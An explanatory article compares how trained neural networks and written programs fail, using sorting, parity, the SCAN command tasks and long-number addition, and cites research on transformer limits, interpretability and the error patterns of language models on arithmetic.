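# Where neural networks fail and conventional software does not, and the dispute over whether networks must be interpretable

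## How a trained network differs from a written program

A neural network is a function built from layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps, and training on examples sets its weights. Conventional software is a program whose steps someone wrote. It includes the code that runs banks and autopilots, as well as symbolic AI such as planners, search programs and systems of if-then rules. Both kinds of system can play Go, forecast the weather or warn a pilot of a collision, but they tend to fail in different ways, and engineers find and repair their faults differently. Much of the argument over networks in medicine, aviation and driving is about whether a system that nobody can read should make decisions on which lives depend.

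### Layers, weights and training

One layer of a network computes

y = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

Here x is a list of input numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, W is a table of weights, and b is a list of offsets. Each row of W produces one weighted sum of the inputs. The layer adds the matching offset to each sum and replaces any negative result with zero. Its output y becomes the input of the next layer. Without the step that replaces negative results with zero, a stack of a hundred layers could do no more than a single layer of weighted sums.

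Two such units are enough to pick the larger of two non-negative numbers, since max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b). The pair 5 and 3 gives 2 + 3, and the pair 3 and 5 gives 0 + 5. A person could choose those weights by hand. Training finds weights by correction instead. It starts from random values, runs the network on examples with known answers, and measures the error with a formula called the loss, L. It then works out, for every weight w, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

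w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where η is the size of the step. After many thousands of rounds the error on the examples is usually small. Nobody has told the network a rule, and the procedure puts no direct pressure on what the weights compute for inputs unlike the examples. Early networks such as the perceptron of the 1950s had a single trained layer, while the largest networks today have many layers and billions of weights.

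### Language models

A language model is a network trained to predict the next token of a text. A token is a unit such as a word fragment or a group of digits. Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation.

The transformer's main ingredient is attention, which lets the computation at one token draw on other tokens. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query with the key of each token it may draw on to get one score per token. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the network uses these weights to average the values. *Categorical Tools for Natural Language Processing* (2022) gives the formula as Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V,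 where d is the length of a key. Training sets the tables that produce the queries, keys and values, so it also determines which tokens draw on which.

The model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. An answer of 200 tokens takes 200 runs, and a wrong token early on stays in the input to every later run. Many models now write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before the answer. This gives them more runs and a place to keep partial results, but errors can still accumulate. *BeyondBench* (2025) examined 500 failures for each of two types of model. Models without extended reasoning tended to go wrong in setting up the problem or in the first few steps. Reasoning models set the problem up correctly, carried out many steps and then lost track of the state they had reached.

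### Sorting a list both ways

Sorting is a good task for comparison because the right answer is not in dispute. A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do for every permitted input. For sorting, it requires that the output be in order and that it contain exactly the items of the input, each as often as before. *VeGo* (2026), which describes a verification tool for teaching, writes the second condition as multiset(A) = multiset(A′), where a multiset is a collection that counts repeats and ignores order. This condition is easy to forget, but without it, a program that always returned an empty list would meet the specification.

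Insertion sort is a written program that sorts a list. It takes the items one at a time and inserts each into its place among those already handled. After k items, the handled part is in order and contains the first k items of the input. This is true for k = 1, and each insertion keeps it true, so it holds when the list runs out. That argument covers lists of any length. For more complicated algorithms, people use a computer to check the reasoning. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (Drămnesc, Jebelean and Stratulat, 2026) proves a variant of the patience sort algorithm correct in two proof systems. One of them, Rocq, runs each finished proof through a small checking program, so a reader who trusts the checker need not trust every step its users took.

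Written programs fail too, usually because of a coding error or an incomplete specification. In *Extra, Extra*, Bloch (2006) described a fault in the binary search he had written for Java's standard library, a routine that finds an item in a sorted list by repeated halving. It computed a midpoint as (low + high) / 2. For lists of about a billion items, the sum can exceed 2³¹ − 1, the largest value the program's integers can hold. The sum then turns negative and the program crashes. The computer scientist Jon Bentley had published a proof of a program with the same fault, but the proof held only for mathematical integers, which never overflow. The error remained in Java for about nine years, and mergesort programs shared it, but once someone had found it, they could fix it by changing one line to low + (high − low) / 2.

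In *Fixing the Sorting Algorithm for Android, Java and Python*, de Gouw and de Boer (2015) describe a second fault, which they found when it stopped them from proving TimSort correct. TimSort, the default sorting routine in Java and Python, looks for stretches of the list that are already in order, called runs, keeps their lengths on a stack and merges them. Java's version reserved memory for the stack on the assumption that each run is longer than the next two together. Suppose the lengths are 120, 80, 25, 20 and 30. The program merges 25 and 20, which leaves 120, 80, 45 and 30, checks that 80 exceeds 45 + 30, and stops. It does not check 120 against 80 + 45, which is now larger. With enough violations of this kind, the stack outgrows its memory and the program crashes. According to CWI, the Amsterdam institute where they worked, proving a corrected version took more than two million applications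 of inference rules and thousands of manual steps.

*On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort* (2018) found that the Java code still lacked the missing check and had room for only 49 runs, and it gave an input that needs 50. *Verifying OpenJDK's LinkedList using KeY* (2019) counted 877 reported bugs in the Java library that includes TimSort. Conventional software is not generally free of errors, but it has the advantage that an engineer can trace faults like these to particular lines, explain why those lines are wrong and change them.

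Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer to sort lists. They gave it 150,000 lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50, each followed by the same numbers in order. Instead of a specification, training used these examples and a loss that grows when the network gives the correct next number a low probability. In this tiny network, the learned method is readable. At each step, attention goes mainly to the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one just written, and the network copies that number to the output.

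The network's sorting method resembles an algorithm, except that its comparisons are matters of degree. A written program such as insertion sort tests whether 12 is less than 15, and the test works the same way for a gap of 1 as for a gap of 40. The network gives 12 more attention than 15, by a margin that depends on how far apart the numbers are and how often such cases appeared in training. Large jumps between neighbouring numbers were rare in the training lists. The average loss was 0.037 for one group of number pairs that made up 28% of the training data, and 0.58 for a group that made up 0.25%. A network that Urdshals and Urdshals trained on closely spaced lists also had a considerably larger loss on lists with wider gaps.

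Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers on an even simpler task, picking the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, to see how much they could prove about the networks' accuracy. The average accuracy was 99.92%. To establish that figure exactly, they had to run each network on all 64⁴ possible inputs, nearly 17 million, and four numbers was the longest list for which they found this feasible. They then used their understanding of the mechanism (attention rises steeply with the size of a number, and the network copies what it attends to) to construct shorter proofs. One needed about four million times fewer operations and guaranteed an accuracy of 95.3% on average. Even shorter proofs guaranteed 70% or less. The guarantees are lower than the true accuracy because the networks' weights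 contain small irregularities that the explanation doesn't cover, and a proof has to assume that these combine in the most harmful way.

Full-sized language models can only be checked by testing. *SortBench* (Herbold, 2025) asked seven models to sort lists of 2 to 256 numbers or words, and scored order and faithfulness to the input separately, much as the formal specification does. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 0.997 for order and 0.970 for faithfulness on the basic lists. On long lists, all the models dropped items or added new ones, and even lists that were already in order sometimes came back changed. DeepSeek-r1, a reasoning model, sometimes scored higher for order on longer lists while its faithfulness score fell sharply. It was returning sorted lists that did not match the input, which the specification's second condition is meant to rule out.

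Longer lists fail more often partly because small error rates compound. If a model copied each item correctly with probability 0.999, independently of the rest, a list of 8 would be complete 99% of the time and a list of 256 only 77% of the time. The meaning of the items can also cause errors. When Herbold asked for number words in alphabetical order, o3-mini often converted them into numerals and sorted those. These scores are from early 2025, and the failures have been shrinking. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet made no mistakes on an ordering task when it could reason at length, and GPT-5 came close to matching it on a list of US presidents.

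When a network fails, there is no faulty line of code to correct. Developers can add training examples, but further training may shift any of the weights, so they have to retest what worked before. Users can change the instructions. *SEPO* (2026) improved the instructions for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, and stopped it from inventing words and breaking the output format when sorting. The model's accuracy still fell from 79% on lists of up to five words to 31% on lists of sixteen or more. The obvious fix is to let the model call a sorting program. In Herbold's trials, some of o3-mini's reasoning summaries included the remark that Python's sorting function would be more convenient.

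### Why use a network at all

Nobody should use a network for sorting if a written program is available. Networks are useful for tasks for which nobody can write the program. People can recognise a friend's face in poor light and after ten years, but no one has managed to describe what they recognise in terms of pixel brightness. Photographs labelled with names are comparatively easy to collect, and training needs little else. But without that description, nobody can write a full specification against which to prove the network correct.

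For a long time this mattered little. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the field developed on low-stakes decisions, such as reading handwriting, classifying images on the internet and placing advertisements, where one wrong answer does no great harm. It became a problem when the field moved to decisions where a wrong answer does serious harm. Deep learning (training networks with many layers) can also improve conventional software. According to *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model* (2025), it has led to improvements that are now part of a standard C++ sorting routine, which people can inspect like any other conventional code.

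### Three questions for every case

For any task, one can ask whether the network gives the right answer, whether anyone can show that it will, and whether anyone can explain why it gave that answer.

A high average score is only partial evidence that a network is right, because networks are often brittle, meaning that they make large errors when the input changes in ways that should not matter or is unlike the training data. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, gave twelve language models engineering problems, some of them physically impossible. Anthropic's Opus 5 rejected only 1 of 20 steel beams whose load exceeded the point of collapse, although it calculated such limits almost exactly in separate questions. When Yang and Wang asked only whether the load or speed was achievable for a new set of beams and spinning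 disks, Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs and none of the possible ones. Answering the fuller question was partly reasonable, since three of the four quantities it asked for remain valid after collapse. But rewording the request helped on the original beams and not consistently on new designs. Two newer models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, rejected all 70 impossible designs they received with the full question.

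Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, by proof where possible and otherwise by testing. Testing covers only the inputs someone tried. For a written program, a proof can extend the guarantee to all other inputs, unless it rests on a hidden assumption, as Bentley's did. For a network, such a proof is rarely practical, and without a specification it isn't even well defined.

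Anyone who has a network's file can print its weights, but reading them does not tell a person why the network gives its outputs. This problem is called opacity. One response is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to see directly how it reaches its outputs, such as a short list of rules or a table of points to add up. Another is to keep the opaque model and use a second method to produce a post-hoc explanation, for instance by fitting a simple model to the network's outputs. Such an explanation may be wrong about the network. If the simple model matches the network's output on 95 inputs out of 100, then on the other five it gives reasons for an answer the network never gave. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate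 bad practice, and that designers should make models interpretable from the start. Mechanistic interpretability, which includes the studies of small sorting and maximum-finding transformers, tries to recover the network's computation itself from its weights and activations (the numbers that pass between layers).

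## Parity and invented commands as early tests of rule following

Like sorting, parity and composition each have an exact specification and a short program that meets it. Parity means deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Composition tasks include carrying out "jump twice" after learning "jump" and "walk twice" separately. Researchers have used both for decades to test whether networks learn rules or only something that resembles them. A program for parity needs one variable, which starts at "even" and switches each time the program reads a one, so the same few lines work for a string of any length.

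### XOR and the book *Perceptrons*

For two digits, odd parity is the function called XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. Suppose a single unit outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t, and 0 otherwise. To compute XOR, its weights and threshold have to satisfy four inequalities:

| Input | Correct output | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 ≤ t |
| (1, 0) | 1 | w₁ > t |
| (0, 1) | 1 | w₂ > t |
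| (1, 1) | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ t |

Adding the second and third inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. The first inequality means t is not negative, so 2t is at least t and w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the fourth. No suitable weights exist, so training cannot find them. A second layer solves the problem, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals 0, 1, 1 and 0 on the four inputs.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved a much more general result in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). The perceptrons they studied had a layer of fixed detectors, each of which took input from some of the points in a picture, and one trained unit that computed a weighted sum of the detectors' outputs. Such a machine can compute the parity of n points only if at least one detector takes input from all n.

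The proof uses the fact that parity depends only on k, the number of active points, so averaging a working perceptron over all rearrangements of the points gives another that works. The averaged sum is a polynomial in k of degree at most the number of points that any one detector sees. This polynomial must lie below the threshold at k = 0, above it at k = 1, below it at k = 2, and so on up to k = n. It crosses the threshold n times, so its degree is at least n. Minsky and Papert also showed that deciding whether a figure is connected (all in one piece) requires detectors that see more and more points as the picture grows.

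These theorems apply to local detectors followed by a single weighted sum, so they do not show that multilayer networks fail at parity. A layer of n units can compute parity if the first unit switches on when at least one input is 1, the second when at least two are, and so on, and the output unit adds their signals with alternating signs. Each of these units connects to every input, as the theorem requires. Researchers already knew that networks of threshold units could compute any function of zeros and ones, but they lacked a good way to train several layers. Minsky and Papert suspected but did not prove that extending perceptrons to more layers would be "sterile".

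Accounts of the book's effect differ. The common one is that it turned funding agencies away from networks and towards symbolic AI for more than a decade. Some evidence for this comes from a 1971 report for funders, in which Minsky and Papert wrote that they believed networks with hidden layers could do little more than simple perceptrons. They later argued that research had stalled because nobody had found a better learning rule than the one Frank Rosenblatt devised for his original perceptron. Research groups were also competing for money and staff, and wanted far more computing power than they could get. Bernard Widrow, who worked on networks at the time, called the proofs "pretty much irrelevant" because they came a decade after Rosenblatt's machine. In 1986, David Rumelhart and colleagues reported that they had overcome the problems the book presented, and called its pessimism about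 learning in multilayer networks misplaced.

### What a transformer can represent

Parity became a test again when transformers replaced recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time. A recurrent network carries a list of numbers from each symbol to the next, and one of these numbers can serve as the program's variable. A transformer processes all positions in parallel through a fixed number of layers.

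Hahn (2019) proved two limits in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*. The first concerns hard attention, a simplified version in which each attention computation uses only the highest-scoring position. Fixing a small fraction of the input digits in the right way can draw every layer's attention to them. The output then depends on only a bounded number of the remaining digits, however long the string is. Flipping any other unfixed digit changes the string's parity but not the transformer's output, so the transformer must be wrong on one of the two strings.

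Hahn's result is weaker for real transformers, which use soft attention that averages over many positions. Flipping one digit out of n changes the final activations by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. Two long strings that differ in one digit have opposite parity but produce almost the same activations, so the model's probabilities approach those of a guess. This limits the model's confidence but not its accuracy, since a very small difference can still have the right sign.

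*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) constructs a transformer that computes parity perfectly. Its first layer averages the digits to get k/n, the share of ones, and the network compares this with a label i/n attached to each position i. They match at position k, and the second layer checks whether k is odd or even. Only one position in n carries the signal, so the signal shrinks as the input gets longer, as Hahn proved it must. Layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales the activations, can enlarge the signal and make the model confident.

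That construction needs position labels that depend on the length of the string, which is not how transformers usually work. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, removed this and other impractical assumptions with a four-layer construction. They also proved that one layer is never enough. Their argument uses average sensitivity, the number of positions at which flipping the digit changes the answer, averaged over all strings of a given length:

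as(f) = (1/2ⁿ) · Σₓ (number of positions i at which flipping xᵢ changes f(x)).

For a string of n digits, parity has an average sensitivity of n, because flipping any digit changes the answer. The average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer grows roughly like √n. One layer can compute majority, which is whether more than half of the digits are ones. At 10,000 digits, majority has an average sensitivity of about 80, compared with 10,000 for parity.

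As in Minsky and Papert's theorem, the impossibility depends on what stays fixed as the input grows. Hsu (2026) points out in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* that one attention layer can compute parity if the small network that processes its output can grow with the string.

Fixed depth is a more serious limit on harder problems. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) showed that transformers whose numbers have realistic precision can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve using a reasonable number of gates that count their inputs. Parity is in TC⁰, but if standard conjectures in complexity theory are right, several simple-sounding problems are not, such as tracking five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps or deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. The limit comes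 from parallel processing, which also makes transformers quick to train on large amounts of text.

A chain of thought relaxes this limit. For parity, the model can write the running answer after each digit, so that 1 0 1 1 produces 1 1 0 1. Each step needs only the last written digit and the next input digit, which is XOR again. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much the extra steps add:

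| Written steps for an input of length n | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little more |
| About n | Includes anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, such as the cups problem |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that ordinary programs solve in polynomial time |

The results in the lower two rows assume idealised attention and a slightly generalised layer normalisation, and the last could require an impractical number of steps. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of these results, transformers can imitate any computer program if the number of steps is unlimited.

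### What training finds

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) notes that most theory has dealt with what transformers can express, and much less with what they learn.

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) showed that weights which compute a highly sensitive function, such as parity, must lie where the loss is very steep, so a small change to them raises the error sharply. The problem gets worse as strings get longer. Majority shows no comparable change. Because training proceeds by small changes to the weights, solutions like the ones for parity are hard to find and keep.

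Experiments are consistent with this. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) trained the same four-layer design on counting, majority and parity tasks and tested it on longer strings. The parity task was to accept strings with an even number of a's below a fixed maximum. Half of the wrong strings had an odd number of a's and the other half had too many, so the networks had to check both conditions. They did well on longer strings in counting and majority, scoring above 96% on majority at every setting for one set of test lengths, but not in parity. Four layers are enough in the construction by Kozachinskiy and colleagues, so depth alone does not explain the failure.

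Written steps also make learning easier. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derived upper bounds on the error after training on parity. The bounds grow exponentially with string length if the model answers in one pass, but only linearly if it writes the steps. They do not show that the one-pass error is actually that large, but they fit the other results. The form of the steps matters too. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), transformers trained on ordinary written steps for parity failed on longer strings, while a format designed to suit what transformers learn worked at up to twice the training length. The one-variable program works on strings of any length. Networks also have trouble with length in other tasks, including long sums.

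### "John loves Mary"

The second test began as an argument about the human mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this property systematicity and argued that networks fail to explain it.

In a symbolic system, the thought that John loves Mary is a structure such as loves(John, Mary). Its parts, "John", "Mary" and "loves", have fixed places, so a system that can build it can also build loves(Mary, John). A programmer could block the second formula only by adding a special rule. A network represents the whole thought as a pattern of activations, and nothing requires this pattern to contain separate parts that could change places. Training may produce a network that handles both sentences, or one that handles only the first. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted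 that a network could be systematic by implementing a symbolic system, as a computer's circuits do, but they argued that the symbolic description would then explain why it was systematic.

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, replied with a way to build such structure from vectors. Let John be (1, 0) and Mary (0, 1), and let the roles of lover and loved also be (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding the vectors for John and Mary gives (1, 1) whoever loves whom. Smolensky instead multiplied each person's vector by the vector for their role to get a small table of numbers, called a tensor product, and then added the tables:

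John loves Mary = [1 0; 0 1], Mary loves John = [0 1; 1 0].

The semicolon separates the rows of the table. Multiplying the first table by the role vector for "lover" gives (1, 0), the vector for John. The two thoughts are different, but a network that can form one has everything it needs to form the other.

The reply shows that networks can have systematic structure, but the designer has to supply it. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) point out in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* that Smolensky accepted that it takes considerable ingenuity to give a network what symbolic systems have almost automatically. His method also leaves open whether an ordinary network would learn to work this way from examples.

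### The SCAN commands

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned that question into an experiment. They created SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words, each with exactly one correct sequence of actions. "Jump left" means turn left and jump. "Jump around left" means doing this four times, and "jump around left twice" means doing it eight times, which makes 16 actions. An interpreter for these commands needs only a short list of rules, such as:

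- do(x twice) = do(x), do(x)
- do(x and y) = do(x), do(y)
- do(x after y) = do(y), do(x)

The letters x and y are variables, so the rules apply to any command. Lake and Baroni trained 180 designs of recurrent network on part of the commands and tested them on the rest. The best design for each test did as follows, averaged over five training runs:

| Commands missing from training | Accuracy on them |
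|---|---|
| A random 20% | 99.8% |
| All that need 24 or more actions | 20.8% |
| All combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| All combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

In the last two tests, the networks saw "turn left" or "jump" on its own many times, and saw the other verbs in every combination. They did well on "turn left" because they had often produced the action of turning left in context, for commands such as "walk left". The jumping action occurred only in response to "jump" on its own. Adding eight combined commands with "jump" to the training data raised accuracy to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%. The networks could therefore learn the pattern for jumping, but they needed examples of it, while the interpreter needs only the meaning of the new verb.

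Even in the successful case, the networks did not appear to follow rules. One carried out "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left". In the length test, Lake and Baroni forced the networks to produce the correct number of actions, to check whether they failed only because they stopped too early. The best network's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, so early stopping explained only part of the failure.

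The near-perfect score in the first row of the table comes from testing on a random sample of the data, as developers usually do. The sample contained the same kinds of combinations as the training data, so the test could not show how the network would handle a word used in a new way.

Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) showed in *Jump to better conclusions* that SCAN does not always measure the kind of generalisation it was designed for. When they reversed the task, asking networks to turn actions back into commands, success on SCAN did not guarantee success on the reversed task. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a follow-up in which convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring words layer by layer, generalised better than recurrent ones but still made errors that followed no rule.

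### A network trained for composition

Six years later, Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, reported that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They used a standard transformer but changed how it was trained. Each training example was a small language of invented words. The input might show that "dax" means a red disc, "fep" a blue one, and "dax blicket" three red discs, and then ask for "fep blicket". The words had other meanings in the next example, so memorising them did not help, and training rewarded the network for working out the rules from the examples in the input. Lake and Baroni compared the trained network with people and with other models, and concluded that only their training method gave both the systematicity and the flexibility that people show.

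Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the most systematic version of this network on commands that Lake and Baroni had not tried. They kept the three rules of the original test language, generated 100 new commands and ran each with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 commands, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. On one command, its accuracy was 76% when it had to use red in a new way and 41% when it had to use yellow that way, although the choice of colour should make no difference. Some of the errors on this command fit another reasonable way of grouping its words. Planning tasks with disguised names also test whether a system depends on labels that the rule ignores.

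The clearest failures involved repetition. The training languages included rules that repeat a disc between two and eight times, but the network could not learn from examples to repeat it once or nine times. Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained new networks without any rule that produced four discs. These networks were unreliable at producing four, although their training included both shorter and longer outputs. In the interpreter, the number of repetitions is a variable.

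One defence of networks is that people make mistakes too. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that because human composition is imperfect, networks trained towards symbolic behaviour may describe the mind more precisely than purely symbolic models do. Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on their new commands, so it is not known how people would compare, although it would be surprising if people who had learned to repeat something three and five times could not repeat it four times. This defence concerns networks as models of the mind, and an engineer who needs a command interpreter can use a conventional program that makes none of these mistakes.

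The objection applies less clearly to large language models. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) concludes that networks still lack human-like systematic composition. Goodale and Mascarenhas cite a score of 58% for OpenAI's GPT-4 on Lake and Baroni's task, but that result dates from 2023 and is weak evidence about the models of 2026. The other failures they cite come from a small network with a fixed vocabulary of invented words and colours. Large models were trained on far more varied combinations and can write out intermediate steps, so they may well do much better on the same commands.

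A higher score would still not settle Fodor and Pylyshyn's original argument, which was about internal representations. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) separates systematic representations from systematic behaviour. Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate the difference with a language of only four sentences. A lookup table of all four behaves perfectly, but nothing in it explains why the fourth is there, and deleting one entry would leave the other three intact. In the SCAN interpreter, the rule for "twice" has a variable where the verb goes, so anyone who reads the rule can see that a new verb will work. With a trained network, someone has to test the new verb or find out how the network's activations represent verbs.

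## Adding and multiplying long numbers

Long addition is another task with a short program and inputs of any length. Number the digits of a and b from the right, starting at 0. The method that children learn at school computes each digit c of the answer and each carry r as

cₖ = (aₖ + bₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10, rₖ = ⌊(aₖ + bₖ + rₖ₋₁) / 10⌋,

where "mod 10" keeps the last digit, the brackets mean rounding down, and the carry into column 0 is zero. For 347 + 152, the columns add up to 9, 9 and 4, nothing carries, and the answer is 499. For 348 + 152, the units add up to 10, the carry makes the tens add up to 10 as well, and the answer is 500.

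A program that repeats these two steps handles a thousand digits as reliably as three, if the programmer picks a suitable number type. Python's integers can have as many digits as needed. JavaScript's standard numbers are exact only up to 2⁵³, about nine quadrillion, and beyond that they round without warning. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test of language models on seven multiplications, this rounding made the expected answer to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789 wrong until an update corrected it in June 2026.

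### Sums of up to 100 digits

In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google tested how well language models add. They generated 100 pairs of random numbers for each length from 1 to 100 digits, 10,000 sums in all, and told the models to write only the answer. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B, plus a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. They marked leniently, counting a response with several numbers as correct if any of them was right.

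The accuracy of every model without code execution fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most of them already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. Larger models generally did better. Some models did better on certain longer sums than on shorter ones, which would be strange for a program that repeats one step per column.

The prompt asked for only the answer, so the models could not show their working in the response. Bie and colleagues tried several other prompts, but none gave significantly better accuracy. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones add much better.

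Most of the wrong answers were of two kinds. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one had moved sideways. The correct sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011. Moving the first number one place to the left gives 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006, so an answer that begins with 567900 suggests the model misaligned the digits. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as a misalignment error only if at least its first six digits matched a shifted sum, which a random answer would do about 0.002% of the time.

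A close carry error occurs next to a column whose digits, plus any carry into it, add up to 9 or 10. The models sometimes wrongly carried when the total was 9 or failed to carry when it was 10. In 11 + 19, the units add up to 10, and missing the carry gives an answer in the twenties instead of 30.

| Model | Errors that were misalignments or close carries | More common kind |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | Close carry |
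| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Misalignment |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | Misalignment |

For the other models, the two kinds accounted for 55.6% to 77.5% of errors. A close carry error usually leaves most of the answer correct, while a misalignment tends to make all of it wrong. Some models also produced answers that were far too long, a few of them running to thousands of digits.

### Why 9 and 10 are difficult

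People add from right to left, so they know the carry by the time they reach a column. A language model normally writes the answer from left to right, so it has to write the first digit before the others, even though a carry from the far right can change that digit.

*The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes the problem with a quantity called carry potential. For a given position, it is

Φ = s₁/10 + s₂/100 + s₃/1000 + …,

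where s₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, s₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the carry. For the hundreds digit of 347 + 152, Φ = 9/10 + 9/100 = 0.99, so nothing carries. For 348 + 152, Φ = 9/10 + 10/100 = 1.00, so 1 carries. A written program gets this right because it works with exact digits. A network estimates something like Φ from its activations, and an error of 0.01 in the estimate is enough to make the first digit of either answer wrong.

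The study tested small models from the Qwen and Gemma families on sums of three ten-digit numbers. Errors clustered where Φ was close to a whole number, and most of these errors were off by one. The models' estimates had a noise margin of about 0.12.

On this account, a sum is hard when it is unclear whether a carry occurs, and a long chain of carries need not be a problem. For example, 999,999 + 1 has a long chain of carries but an obvious answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found this pattern in three versions of a model from different stages of training. The models got 96.8% to 100% of sums with long carry chains right, but only 65.6% to 73.8% of sums with misleading near-carries.

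### Digits in groups of three

Misalignment seems to depend partly on how a number is split into tokens. GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left and puts any one or two remaining digits in a final, shorter token. It splits 123456 into 123 and 456, and 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7. People group digits from the right, writing the second number as 1,234,567, so that each group has a fixed place value.

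GPT-5's accuracy rose at every third length. Particularly for longer numbers, it was significantly better when the number of digits was divisible by three, which is when no short token occurs. The size of the shifts also fits this explanation. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which use three-digit tokens, most often misaligned numbers by three places. The Gemini and Gemma models read digits individually and usually misaligned them by one. In both cases the typical shift is one token. (Anthropic does not publish how Claude divides numbers, but Bie and colleagues inferred it from the token counts that its programming interface reports.)

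The trouble may come from mixing tokens of different lengths rather than from longer tokens themselves, since the models that read single digits made more misalignment errors overall. In earlier work cited by Bie and colleagues, GPT-4 added more accurately when separators forced it to group digits from the right. Grouping makes no difference to a conventional program, which converts the text into a number before adding.

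### Many small chances of error

If a model makes an error at each close carry with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a sum with n close carries right with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Roughly one column in five is a close carry, so a 100-digit sum typically has about n = 20 of them. If a model gets each one wrong with probability p = 1%, it gets the whole sum right with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Reducing p to 0.1% would raise its accuracy to 98%.

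Bie and colleagues tested this formula on sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long. They chose p to match each model's overall error rate and then looked at where the first close carry error occurred. Under the formula, the chance of exactly i correct close carries before the first error is p(1 − p)ⁱ. The results were often close to this, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models made fewer errors at the last close carry than the formula predicts, so their chance of error was not the same at every close carry.

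*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) argues that a constant, independent chance of error per digit fits the error rates poorly when the length of the task varies. Raju and Netrapalli gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, with reasoning switched on, about 200,000 prompts covering eight repetitive tasks, such as addition, multiplication and reversing a list. In their explanation, each step should draw on only a few digits, but slightly wrong weights let some attention fall on irrelevant ones. This noise builds up with the length of the input, and the model writes a wrong digit when the noise crosses a threshold.

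Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which an error can plausibly go. For q = 2 it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r·c²)),

where c is the length of the task. If r were 0.0001, accuracy would be 98% at a length of 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. It stays close to 100% for short inputs and then drops quickly, whereas under the independent-error formula each extra step costs the same proportion. The two studies can both be right if p grows with the length of the sum, since Bie and colleagues held the number of close carries fixed in their test.

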